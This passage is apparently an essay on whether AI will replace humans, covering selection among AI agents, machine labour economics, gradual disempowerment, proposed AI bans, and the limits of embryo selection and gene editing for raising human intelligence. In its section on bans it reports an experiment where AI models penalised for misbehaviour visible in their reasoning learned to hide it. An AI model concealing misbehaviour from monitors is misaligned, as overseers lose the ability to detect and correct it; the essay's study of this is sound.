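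Even breeders can get traits they did not want. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes populations of 20 AI agents that ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with slightly different written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, the agents solved an arithmetic problem. In one market, an agent earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong, and paid one unit for each token it produced. Agents started with 1,000 units, so one that used 309 tokens per answer, the average in the first round, went bankrupt in its fifth round. The program replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose instructions were an altered copy of a highly profitable agent's. Across ten runs, average token use fell from 309 to 160, and accuracy from 37 to 10 per cent. In another market, which fined agents for wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent.

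No agent knew the payment rule or received any feedback, so none could have been deliberately exploiting it. The rule was crude, and a real customer would soon notice wrong sums, but customers often cannot check harder work. The result also counts against the simplest reading of the fourth premise, because selection favours whatever spreads, and the less capable agents took over in the market that charged for tokens.

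Butler hoped that machines would treat people kindly because the machines would need them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models when this need would lead AI to help people. Helping people slows an AI lineage's growth somewhat, and if everyone benefits from the help, including rival lineages, selection will not favour it. But systems that share software and hardware can fail together, and selection could favour helping if people then choose to restore the systems that helped them.

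Suppose a selfish lineage doubles in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth a shared failure destroys 99.9 per cent of it. Over the decade it shrinks by about half (2⁹ × 0.001 ≈ 0.51). A helpful lineage grows 1.9-fold in each good year, but if people restore it to half its pre-failure size, it ends the decade about 160 times as large as it began (1.9⁹ × 0.5 ≈ 161).

In Lo and Zhao's model, selection favours helpful systems only if people can tell them from the others and the systems are not too good at restoring themselves. Both conditions can fail over time. AI may become more self-sufficient, and people may stop checking, because whoever checks does the work while everyone shares the benefit. Even if selection still favours some help, it may be too little to prevent human decline. More reassuringly, AIs that cannot restore themselves never drive human numbers to zero in the model, because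 their own numbers fall as people decline. Today's AI hardware still depends on people in this way. However, these conclusions come from a mathematical model, and nobody has measured how strongly human restoration affects which real systems spread.

### Workers that can be copied

Machines could displace people economically without being selfish. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the economist Robin Hanson observes that machines have so far mostly raised wages. When computers do some jobs and people do the rest, better computers make the human jobs more valuable. That changes once a machine can fill a human job and costs little enough to be worth buying. Investors then buy machines until the last one earns only what it costs, and competition brings the human wage for the same work down to that level.

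If P is the price of a machine that does one person's work, r is the interest rate and d is the rate at which P is falling, the wage is

w = (r + d)P.

The d covers the machine's loss in value, which the owner has to recover along with the interest. Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years, which makes d about 0.35. If a machine costs $100,000 and the interest rate is 5 per cent, it must earn about $39,700 a year, ignoring electricity and repairs. No employer would pay a person more than that for the same work. The limit falls to $19,800 after two years and about $1,240 after ten. Machines can keep working at that wage, but a person could not live on it in any rich country.

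Meanwhile the economy grows much faster, because manufacturers can make as many machine workers as it needs. On figures that Hanson calls conservative, world output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Machine workers multiply even faster than output, so they would come to outnumber people.

One objection appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Comparative advantage may keep people employed, but it does not guarantee a living wage. Suppose a machine drafts contracts a thousand times as fast as a person but sorts parcels only ten times as fast. If machines are scarce, it makes sense to keep them drafting and pay people to sort. But if an employer can rent another machine for 50 cents an hour, an hour of human sorting is worth at most 5 cents.

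Another objection is that people and machines may never be perfect substitutes. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* points out that wages can then stay high even if machines could run the economy alone. For example, suppose output is K + √(KL), where K is machinery and L is human labour. With one unit of labour and 100 units of machinery, output is 110 and the wage is 5, or 4.5 per cent of output. With 10,000 units of machinery, the wage rises tenfold to 50 but is only 0.5 per cent of output, so human labour matters much less to the economy.

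Hanson allows for something similar if customers want humans to provide certain services, perhaps for status. In his example, labour's share of output falls from 25 to 5 per cent and stays there, while output doubles every 27 months. Wages would first drop to a fifth of their old level, but growth would restore them in a little over five years.

People can also live on what they own. *What the Future Holds*, which restates Hanson's view in plainer language, predicts that humans will live well above subsistence while machines vastly outnumber them and earn only enough to keep running. Machines would then have replaced humans as the bulk of the population, but anyone who owned enough shares would suffer little hardship. This outcome requires governments to keep protecting human property in an economy that no longer needs human work.

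### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that governments would do so indefinitely. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these institutions need people to run. In the United States, wages account for about 60 per cent of GDP and consumer spending for about 70 per cent. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictatorship needs police, who might refuse an order. If machines did all this work, an institution could thrive while serving people badly. Oil states are a partial precedent, because a government funded by oil depends less on its citizens and tends to be less answerable to them.

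In this account, competition can shift control to machines without any AI seizing power. Firms that insist on human decisions lose business to firms that let AI decide, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may become richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to obtain necessities, which could end in extinction.

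Kulveit and colleagues doubt that one institution could correct another. If a state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for instance, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. This is a serious problem for Hanson's comfortable shareholders, because their property would be only as safe as the laws that protect it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. He thinks it is implausible that society would slide toward catastrophe without real opposition, because people notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. He is right that a forecast should allow for conflict, but conflict makes the outcome less certain and doesn't show that people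 would win. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They fear that AI companies would use their wealth to influence policy and opinion, and that governments would use AI to predict and suppress protest.

### Whether people could refuse

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. It has not become law. In November Casar said a priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

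On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), sets out a plan to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The compact is still a proposal.

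Unlike a ban, a guarantee of human control would let the more capable machines exist but deny them the leading place. If it worked, it would be a direct counterexample to the fourth premise. But humans would need to keep more than formal authority. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still make the decisions but rely on AI to advise them, draft the laws and explain what the law is.

Either policy would have to cover every country able to build such machines, because one that refused could gain an advantage over the rest. Inspectors could probably find the largest training runs today, since these draw so much power. But better software would let developers do the same work with less hardware, so inspectors would have to find ever smaller sites. Evaluators would also need to tell whether a machine was only pretending to behave well. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which developers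 penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping. In Lo and Zhao's own model, good behaviour established by restrictions can fade once the restrictions end.

The hardest requirement for a ban is that it last. A ban with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, its yearly risk of collapse would have to be about 1 in 1,400. A temporary pause, which some people want in order to give genetic enhancement time to work, would not have to last that long.

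This arithmetic supports predictions of replacement that give no date, but it assumes that the risk stays constant. That risk might fall as institutions gained experience with a ban and people came to regard what was banned as unthinkable. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996. That restraint has been fairly easy to maintain because a country gains little by cloning people, whereas it might expect to gain a great deal by building superintelligent machines.

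### Predicting replacement and welcoming it

Successionists think people should not want to prevent replacement. Moravec was proud of the machines as humanity's children, and expected them to escape the slow pace of biological evolution and take on great challenges in the wider universe. On this view, the most valuable things about humanity are its knowledge, culture and intelligence. Machines would inherit and extend these, which matters more than whether humanity's heirs are biological.

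Opponents answer that humanity consists of people, whose lives matter for their own sake and not just for what they pass on. Torres considers the end of the biological species a catastrophe, however impressive its successors. Kulveit and colleagues object that even if everyone remained alive and comfortable, humanity would lose the ability to direct resources toward ends of its own choosing, and most economic activity might serve goals that mean nothing to people. And if machines without experiences replaced people, no one would be left to enjoy what humanity had passed on.

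Moravec and Hendrycks both expected competition to favour machines, but Moravec was pleased and Hendrycks wants to prevent it. The forecast alone doesn't justify either position. Success in competition also doesn't prove worth. One of Hendrycks's examples of a selfish organism is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it and become the fluke's next host. The fluke benefits, but that doesn't make it a worthy heir to the ant. Even if replacement would be terrible, it doesn't follow that people will prevent it.

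The forecast affects what each side should do. If nobody can prevent replacement, people may still have some influence over what kind of minds come next. Those who welcome replacement should care about this as much as those who oppose it, because a process that favors whatever spreads might not produce successors anyone could be proud of.

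## How much genetic enhancement could raise human intelligence

The fifth premise of the argument for replacement is that genetic enhancement cannot keep biological minds ahead for long. Whether that is true depends partly on how much enhancement could raise intelligence. Most estimates are in IQ points. The average IQ is 100 and one standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread, is 15 points, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. IQ does not capture everything people mean by intelligence, but Oxley (2024) notes that it strongly predicts how people fare in education, work and health.

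Estimates of the gain range from a few IQ points, for a service that parents can already buy, to more than a thousand, for genomes that nobody knows how to make.

### Heritability and polygenic scores

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that comes from genetic differences:

h² = genetic variance / total variance.

A heritability of 50 per cent for IQ means that genetic differences account for half of the variance in IQ among the people studied, not that half of each person's IQ comes from genes. The figure can change with people's surroundings even if their genes stay the same. If famine stunted some children in a country and spared others, more of the variation would come from the famine and heritability would fall.

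Researchers usually estimate heritability from twins. Identical twins share all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If the IQs of identical twins correlate at 0.80 and those of fraternal twins at 0.55, the difference of 0.25 reflects half the genetic variance, so heritability is about 0.50. Twin studies find roughly the same heritability for general cognitive ability, according to *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence*, a study of British twins. Heritability rises between childhood and adulthood, perhaps because people increasingly choose surroundings that suit their abilities.

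Choosing an embryo requires knowing which variants matter. To find out, researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people at millions of places where it commonly varies, and estimate how much each variant goes with higher or lower test results. A polygenic score adds up those estimates for one genome:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + …,

where x is the number of copies of a variant (0, 1 or 2) and β is its estimated effect. Companies often advertise their scores as AI, but *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* points out that the final result is still a weighted sum or something very close to one.

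A score's accuracy is the share of a trait's variance it explains, written R², and is usually low. The same critic cites a project that built scores for 813 traits, which explained an average of 1.6 per cent. For intelligence, Oxley reports that the earliest scores explained less than 1 per cent and that two published in 2018 explained 4.4 and 4.8 per cent. The British twin researchers put the best published result at 11 per cent. That is far below the 50 per cent that twin studies attribute to genes, because most effects are too small to measure well and many variants are too rare to appear in the data.

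### The best of ten embryos

Each parent has two copies of most genes and passes on one of each at random, so every embryo receives a new combination. If couples formed at random, half of the genetic variance in a population would lie between families and half among the children of the same parents. A couple choosing among their own embryos can use only the second half.

This gives a simple formula for the expected gain. If a score explains a share R² of the variance in IQ, its predictions have an SD of 15√R² points in the population. Among one couple's embryos the variance is half as large, which makes the SD 15√(R²/2). The highest of n embryos lies on average i of these SDs above their mean, where i, the selection intensity, depends only on n. The expected gain is therefore

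i × 15 × √(R²/2).

For ten embryos, i is about 1.54. A score that explains 10 per cent of the variance gives a gain of 1.54 × 15 × √0.05, or about 5 IQ points. A score that explains 33 per cent gives about 9 points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, treats 9 points as the upper limit for ten embryos because it estimates that common variants account for about a third of the variance in existing test scores. Better tests might raise that share to 44 per cent.

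| Embryos | 10% of variance explained | 19% | 33% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 7.1 | 9.4 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 15.3 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 10.9 | 15.0 | 19.8 | 24.3 |

The last column contains the best-known estimates in the field, from Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They estimated gains of 4.2 points for the best of two embryos, 11.5 for the best of ten, 18.8 for the best of a hundred and 24.3 for the best of a thousand. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, explains that they simulated ten million couples and assumed an SD of 7.5 points among a couple's embryos. The post calls this conservative because siblings' IQs may vary more than that, but siblings also differ for reasons unrelated to genes. The estimates are best read as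 what selection could achieve with a nearly perfect score, because a parent who chose by DNA could gain 11.5 points only if the score captured the whole 7.5. In the formula, that means explaining half of all the variance in IQ, several times what published scores explain.

Even so, Shulman and Bostrom predicted in their abstract that ordinary selection would have significant but probably not drastic effects on society over the next 50 years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Shulman had been a fellow, reprinted the abstract in *New Paper* (2013).

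The table also shows how quickly returns diminish. Choosing from a hundred embryos instead of ten multiplies the gain by only 1.6, because each new embryo is less likely to beat the best one so far. A genetic predictor that explains four times as much variance only doubles the gain.

Few couples have ten embryos to choose from. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the median number in IVF (in vitro fertilisation) at around five, and some of those are lost in freezing, fail to implant or miscarry. The expected gain was only 0.4 points in one group of IVF patients and 0.7 in another when the best score of 2016 was applied to their records, though the same score would in theory have given about 3 points with ten embryos.

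### Nucleus Genomics and the 14-point gap

Parents in the United States can already buy embryo selection for intelligence. *How to Make Superbabies*, a forum essay, says Heliospect was the first company to offer it specifically for enhancement, with an expected gain of about 3 to 7 IQ points. An opinion piece in Live Science (2026) reports that at least two companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, were selling embryo tests for intelligence by February 2026. It adds that Britain, Germany and France ban polygenic embryo selection, though with loopholes. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* estimates the gain from using Herasight's predictor at 6 to 9 IQ points.

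Nucleus launched its embryo service in June 2025, priced at $5,999 according to Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. In December 2026, CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reported that the company says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict height, eye colour and intelligence. The company made its boldest claim in September 2026, when it presented a set of models called Vitruvian. Its chief executive, Kian Sadeghi, wrote on X that AI was rapidly getting smarter and added, "Now, humanity can too", according to Simplify's *Nucleus Genomics*. The announcement included a figure of 14 IQ points, almost a full standard deviation.

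Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that the 14.3 points in Nucleus's technical document is the expected IQ difference between the embryos with the highest and lowest predicted IQ in a set of ten. The top embryo's expected advantage over an average one is about 7.2 points.

The selection formula confirms this reading. In a set of ten embryos, the highest and lowest are each about 1.54 SDs from the mean, or 3.08 SDs apart. If that gap is 14.3 points, one SD is 4.65 points and the top embryo's advantage over the average embryo is 7.2 points. For five embryos the gap should be 2.33 SDs, or 10.8 points, which matches Nucleus's figure. An SD of 4.65 points also implies that the score explains 19 per cent of the variance in IQ, about what Nucleus claims, according to Radar Digital. If 14.3 points were the gain over an average embryo, the score would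 have to explain about 77 per cent of the variance, more than twin studies attribute to all genes combined.

Without the test, the clinic chooses an embryo for other reasons, such as how healthy it looks under the microscope, so on average parents get a child whose predicted IQ is average among their embryos. Buying the test therefore gains them only about half of the advertised gap, which compares the highest-scoring embryo with the lowest. With five embryos, the gain is 5.4 points before any losses in the clinic.

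Even with an expected gain of 7 points, a child's IQ would still depend heavily on chance. Siblings' IQs typically correlate at about 0.5, which implies a standard deviation of about 10.6 points around their family's average. Selecting with a genetic score as accurate as Nucleus's would narrow that spread only slightly. The child from the top-ranked of ten embryos would have nearly a one-in-four chance of an IQ below the average for that couple's possible children. Of two siblings, the one with the higher genetic score would have the higher IQ about 64 per cent of the time.

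### Do the scores work within families?

A genetic score can predict differences between strangers better than it predicts differences between siblings. Suppose well-educated parents tend to have both certain variants and books at home. A study of unrelated people would attribute some of the books' effect to those variants. All of a couple's embryos would grow up in the same home, so that part of the prediction would be useless for choosing among them. The proper test is whether the sibling with the higher score has the higher IQ.

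The British twin researchers ran this test on fraternal twins, who have the added advantage of being the same age. In early adulthood, the score's correlation with general cognitive ability was 0.30 among unrelated people but only 0.15 within twin pairs. For height, the correlation fell only from 0.61 in the population to 0.53 within families. The best of ten embryos would gain 4.9 points at a correlation of 0.30, but about 2.4 at 0.15. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* likewise concludes that about half of the prediction for educational and cognitive outcomes came from differences between families.

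Commercial scores use more data and probably do better than this. Nucleus tested its models on about 40,000 siblings, which is the right kind of test, although the company ran it itself. Some of the apparent improvement comes from an adjustment for measurement error. The UK Biobank, the British health database on which companies rely, measured reasoning with a 13-question test that takes a few minutes, and people who repeat it often get a different result. Genes influence the underlying ability but not these chance differences, so statisticians can reasonably adjust the correlation upward. In one commercial validation, on 4,642 pairs of siblings, the adjustment raised the correlation from 0.36 to 0.46, which increases the expected gain with ten embryos from 5.8 to 7.4 points. The result depends on how unreliable the short test is, and the company has kept its method of building the score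 secret, so outsiders cannot reproduce it.

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, by a critic of the industry, simulated 100,000 families using the best polygenic score that current methods could in principle produce. The best of ten embryos gained about 6 IQ points. That is close to the unadjusted commercial result, so the critics and the companies disagree less about the size of the effect than their language suggests. A fair estimate for ten embryos in 2026 is 2 to 7 points, and the upper half of that range depends on the companies' own work.

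These figures apply to people of European ancestry, who supplied most of the data. Many variants in a score predict intelligence only because they are often inherited with nearby variants that affect it, and these associations differ between populations. When a company tested its score on American children aged nine and ten, the effect size was 89 per cent of the European figure among Hispanic children, 66 per cent among African Americans and 59 per cent among East Asian Americans, although the last group contained only 136 children. The expected gain shrinks in proportion, so a gain of 7.2 points for Europeans would be about 4.8 for African Americans.

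Professional bodies have mostly been critical of polygenic embryo screening. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine said in December 2025 that there was too little evidence of its efficacy and safety to offer it to patients, and that selection for traits such as intelligence was outside reproductive medicine, as Radar Digital reports. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics found no proven clinical benefit, according to Coast FM's *Genetics testing start-up offers to 'genetically optimise' would-be parents' babies*. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, which polices American advertising for the industry, recommended that Nucleus change or drop some of its claims, because the evidence did not show that it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. Nucleus said it would appeal.

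These are objections to selling the service as medicine, and the advertising ruling is plainly right about identifying the best embryo, but none of them shows that the average gain is zero. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) says that the companies' promises have divided scientists too. No one yet has data on adults whose parents chose them as embryos by genetic score, and collecting it will take about two decades.

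A small gain could still matter to a society. If every child gained 7 IQ points and the spread stayed the same, more than four times as many people would have IQs above 145. But parents would have to conceive through IVF, and according to *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, probably no more than a tenth of Americans ever would. Seven points is also very little compared with the lead machines might gain over humans.

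### Iterated embryo selection

Ordinary selection stops after one choice, because the chosen embryo has to grow up before it can have children of its own. Animal breeders get large changes by selecting again in every generation. Iterated embryo selection would do the same in the laboratory, with nobody being born until the end. *Iterated embryo selection* traces the technique in its current form to a description by Shulman in 2009. In their 2014 paper he and Bostrom set out four steps:

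1. Read the DNA of a number of embryos and select those with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from the selected embryos and turn them into sperm and eggs, which should mature within six months.
3. Combine the new sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until large genetic changes have built up.

At six months a round, ten rounds would take five years. On Shulman and Bostrom's assumptions, choosing the best of ten embryos adds at most 11.5 points each round, so five rounds would add about 58 points and ten would add 115 if nothing went wrong. They estimated less than 65 points for five generations and less than 130 for ten. With a score as accurate as Nucleus claims Vitruvian is, each round would add 7.1 points, and ten rounds would add at most 71.

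The gains would shrink from round to round. Once every embryo has two copies of the better variant at some site, selection can gain nothing more there. The score would also become less accurate. Each time a cell makes sperm or eggs, it shuffles stretches of DNA between chromosomes, which gradually separates the markers in the score from the variants that affect intelligence. Cattle breeders can correct for this by measuring each new generation, but embryos can't be tested for intelligence, so errors in the score would accumulate over the rounds and couldn't be corrected until the final children grew up.

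Inbreeding is another problem. If the process began with one couple, the second round would combine sperm and eggs from brothers and sisters, and the resulting embryos would have two identical copies of about a quarter of their genome. Harmful variants that do nothing in a single copy would then take effect. Shulman and Bostrom proposed starting with many donors or using some of the selection to remove harmful variants. But they thought having many donors might put people off, because the final children would be only distantly related to the parents who raised them.

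The missing technology is step two, making eggs and sperm from stem cells, which biologists call in vitro gametogenesis. Researchers have bred healthy mice from eggs grown entirely in the laboratory, but no child is known to have been born from such an egg. Human eggs take longer to develop than mouse eggs, and they mature inside follicles, whose supporting cells are hard to make. The developing cells must also reset the chemical marks that control which genes are active, and mistakes in this process can cause serious disease. Iterated selection would need all of this to work many times in a row.

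*Embryo Selection For Intelligence* called the technique at least ten years off and warned that there is no trend for predicting when it will arrive. Human cloning also once seemed close. But there is a separate, strong commercial motive to develop in vitro gametogenesis, since it would let many infertile couples have genetically related children. It would also improve ordinary selection by letting a couple choose among a hundred embryos or more. Herasight regards it as a priority for that reason, according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. In the table's 19 per cent column, going from five embryos to a hundred would raise the gain from 5.4 to 11.6 points without any iteration.

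### Editing many variants at once

Selection can only work with variants that the parents or donors already have, while editing could introduce others. *Embryo editing for intelligence* points out that editing can also work on a single embryo, whereas selection needs many. A technician would choose the sites to change, put editing molecules into a newly fertilised egg with a guide for each site, let the embryo grow for a few days, check a few of its cells for errors and transfer it to the womb.

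A simple model can estimate how many edits it would take to raise IQ. Suppose 5,000 variants affect IQ, each has a better and a worse version that are equally common, and every better copy adds the same amount. A person has two copies of each variant, or 10,000 in all, of which on average 5,000 are the better version, with an SD of 50. If heritability is 50 per cent, one genetic SD equals 15 × √0.5, or 10.6 IQ points. Fifty more better copies therefore add 10.6 points, or about a fifth of a point each. Raising an embryo's expected IQ by 15 points would take 71 successful edits. In reality, some variants have larger effects than others, and editing those first would reduce the number, but no common variant has a large effect on IQ.

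Finding the right sites is harder for editing than for selection. Embryo selection can use a marker that merely sits near a causal variant, because the two are usually inherited together, but editing that marker would not affect intelligence. If only half of the chosen sites were causal, getting the same 15 points would take 142 edits.

The risk of damage also grows with the number of edits. If each edit had a 99 per cent chance of working without damage, all 71 edits would succeed in 49 per cent of embryos. At 95 per cent, they would all succeed in only about one embryo in 38. The original form of CRISPR, the best-known editing tool, is far less reliable than that in embryos. It cuts both strands of the DNA and relies on the cell to repair the break. In experiments that Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University published in 2020, about half of the cuts at one site in human embryos stayed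 unrepaired, and the embryos often lost part or all of the chromosome. Newer tools can rewrite single DNA letters without cutting both strands, which avoids most of this damage, but they can still change the wrong letter, including one next to the target.

Some embryos also become mosaics, in which only some cells carry the edit. Testing a few cells would not reveal what the rest contain, and the tested cells do not go on to form the child.

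Pigs bred as organ donors for people carry 69 genetic edits, but 59 of those disabled copies of the same virus, which one guide RNA could target. Scientists also made the edits in cultured cells, then cloned the pigs from cells in which the editing had worked. Editing 71 different sites, each with its own guide, would be much harder. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight told SynBioBeta that editing many sites at once "may be quite a few years away".

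Culturing the cells first would also be the sensible way to edit a human genome, since technicians could read the whole genome of each colony and discard the failures. Turning an edited cell into a child would then require either cloning or eggs and sperm made from stem cells. Iterated selection is held up by the lack of such eggs and sperm. If they become available, they could also remove the worst safety problem in editing, and both methods may become practical at about the same time.

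### Hsu's hundred standard deviations

None of these methods has an obvious limit until every variant in the genome is the better one. Stephen Hsu, who expects people and machines to improve together, has estimated that a person with such a genome would be about 100 standard deviations above average, which would correspond to an IQ of more than 1,000. His *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) explains the view behind the estimate, that intelligence is influenced by a very large number of variants whose small effects mostly add up.

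The estimate follows from the model used for editing. Take N variants with equal effects, each in two equally common versions.

1. A person has 2N copies, and each has an even chance of being the better version. The average number of better copies is N.
2. The variance of that number is 2N × ½ × ½ = N/2, so its SD is √(N/2).
3. The best possible genome has 2N better copies, which is N more than average.
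4. In SDs, the distance from the average to the best is N / √(N/2) = √(2N).

With 5,000 variants, √(2N) is 100, and with 10,000 it is 141. The more variants there are, the less each one matters, but the further away the best genome lies, because the good and bad copies almost cancel out in ordinary people. Hardly anyone gets far from an even split, just as nobody who tosses a coin 10,000 times gets anywhere near 10,000 heads. The chance of conceiving the best genome naturally would be one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, a number with 3,011 digits.

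The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on the assumptions. Equal effects are the most favourable case. If 50 of the 5,000 variants had ten times the effect of the others, the distance would fall from 100 SDs to 77. The frequencies matter more. If the better version of each variant has a frequency p, the distance becomes

√(2N(1 − p)/p).

If 90 per cent of copies in the population are the better version, the best genome is only 33 SDs above average, and at 99 per cent it is 10. If the better versions were rare, the distance would be more than 100 SDs. Nobody knows how common the better versions are, but natural selection tends to keep harmful variants uncommon, so the true distance could well be much less than 100 SDs even if the rest of the model is correct.

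The model also assumes that effects keep adding up. They nearly do among existing people, and the British twin researchers found no sign that their scores predicted differently at the extremes. But their score correlated with adult ability at only 0.30, so even a person 3 SDs above average on the score had a predicted IQ just 0.9 SDs, or 13 points, above average. A slight curve would be undetectable over that narrow range but would greatly change predictions far beyond it. Suppose that a genome the model places x SDs above average actually produces a gain of x − 0.02x² SDs. At one SD the loss is a fiftieth of an SD, too small for any present study to detect. The gain would peak at 12.5 SDs, when x is 25, and a genome with x at 100 would be 100 SDs worse than average.

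Interactions between genes could produce such a curve. For example, a variant that speeds up the growth of connections between neurons might help by itself, while hundreds of such variants together could produce too many connections. The combinations that Hsu's estimate relies on have never occurred in people, so there is no evidence about them either way.

Hsu's supporters can reply that breeders have pushed traits in other species well beyond their original range. In an experiment that began in Illinois in 1896, maize breeders raised the oil content of kernels from under 5 per cent to about 20 per cent over a hundred generations. This is good evidence that additive variation can change a trait greatly, but weaker evidence about intelligence, because oil content is a much simpler trait and a maize plant in a field can survive changes that would have ruined it in the wild. Maximising oil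 in maize or milk in cows would also have brought little advantage in the wild, whereas intelligence was useful to our ancestors, so evolution may already have made some of the easy improvements.

Breeding on that scale also changes traits that nobody selected. Chickens bred for rapid growth, for example, often have weak legs and hearts. For small increases in intelligence, the side effects look mostly harmless or even good. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* reports that variants linked to higher intelligence also tend to be linked to less disease. But these findings come from ordinary people, so they cannot rule out harm from much larger increases. Larger brains, for instance, would strain the limits already set by childbirth, energy use and heat.

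The last difficulty is that an IQ score is essentially a rank, which test-makers convert to a scale with a fixed average and SD. A score of 145 means doing better than about 99.87 per cent of people. The highest rank among eight billion people would be an IQ of about 195, so there is nobody to compare with a person at 300, and no test could distinguish 300 from 1,000. Hsu's figure of 100 SDs counts better copies of genetic variants. It does not measure how many more problems someone could solve, or how much faster, which is what would matter in a comparison with machines.

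These objections weaken Hsu's figure more than the idea behind it. A tenth of that figure, 10 genetic SDs, would still raise intelligence by about 106 IQ points, putting the average enhanced person above the most intelligent human now alive. Nothing known about genetics rules that out. It would take about 500 correct edits in the simple model, or roughly fifteen rounds of iterated selection at 7.1 points each with no losses, and nobody has yet completed one round in humans.

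## Whether redesigned biology could match machines

A person ten genetic SDs above average would still think with ordinary neurons in an ordinary skull, but genetic engineers might eventually change both. The argument's second and third premises compare computers with the brain as it evolved, which had to fit through the mother's pelvis at birth and run on scarce food. Engineers replace chip designs every year or two. If they could redesign living tissue as freely, they would start with a material that learns from little data, repairs itself and already supports human intelligence on 20 watts. AI would help them, so each advance in machines would also help improve brains faster, and biological minds might keep pace indefinitely.

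### Hsu's century of enhanced humans

Hsu forecast a partnership of this kind in a 2015 essay for Nautilus, *Don’t Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*. Better minds would invent better machine learning, geneticists would use it to improve the DNA behind intelligence, and the people born as a result would improve machine learning further. He expected enhanced humans to drive change for the next 100 years, while ordinary people rapidly lost the ability to follow it. After that, he thought, enhanced humans might be overtaken too, which would make genetic enhancement a transitional stage, though a long one.

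The hundred-year figure depends on Hsu's view of AI research as a search through a practically infinite range of possible programs. Evolution had found intelligence by testing trillions of creatures over billions of years, and he thought people had little idea how to find it faster. A handful of geniuses, such as Alan Turing and John von Neumann, had led the computer revolution, and neural networks were already stretching very bright people to their limits. Someone might get lucky with a design that worked for reasons no one fully understood, but Hsu found it hard to imagine systematic improvement without deeper understanding.

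Since 2015, developers have improved neural networks largely by training bigger ones on more data with more computing power. The results have been predictable enough for companies to plan around, even though nobody understands in much detail how the networks work inside. The researchers were very able, but none of them was genetically enhanced. Their systems have since proved conjectures that human mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

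Hsu expected predictions of traits from DNA to improve suddenly within about a decade, once researchers had data on around a million genomes. Predictions of height have become quite good, but predictions of intelligence are still much weaker.

Hsu expected enhancement to be only getting started by 2050, so it is too early to call the whole forecast wrong. But he assumed machines would need help from exceptional people for decades after that. The children whose parents chose them for intelligence are still very young, and AI has advanced without their help.

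Rare genius might still be needed to make AI safe, because controlling a system may well require a deep understanding that improving it did not. A commenter on the forum post *The biological intelligence explosion* suggests that genetic engineering may be what makes people smart enough to build a safe AI. This would be a reason to want smarter people in charge of machines, but it does not suggest that those people could match the machines.

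### Good's argument with people in it

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, gave the classic argument that machine intelligence could run away from ours. With "person" in place of "machine", it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent person would far surpass every existing person in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing better people is an intellectual activity.
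3. An ultraintelligent person could therefore design people who were more intelligent still, and they could do the same.
4. The result would be an intelligence explosion that left existing people far behind.

The substitution works well as far as the logic goes. Neither version is complete, however, because an explosion also requires that the gains do not shrink too fast. Suppose the first round of redesign adds g points on some scale of ability, and each later round adds r times as much as the one before. After n rounds the total gain is

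g(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

If g is 10 and r is 0.8, the total never exceeds 50 points, however many rounds there are. If r is 1.2, ten rounds add about 260 points and the gains keep growing. Nobody knows what r would be for people or for machines.

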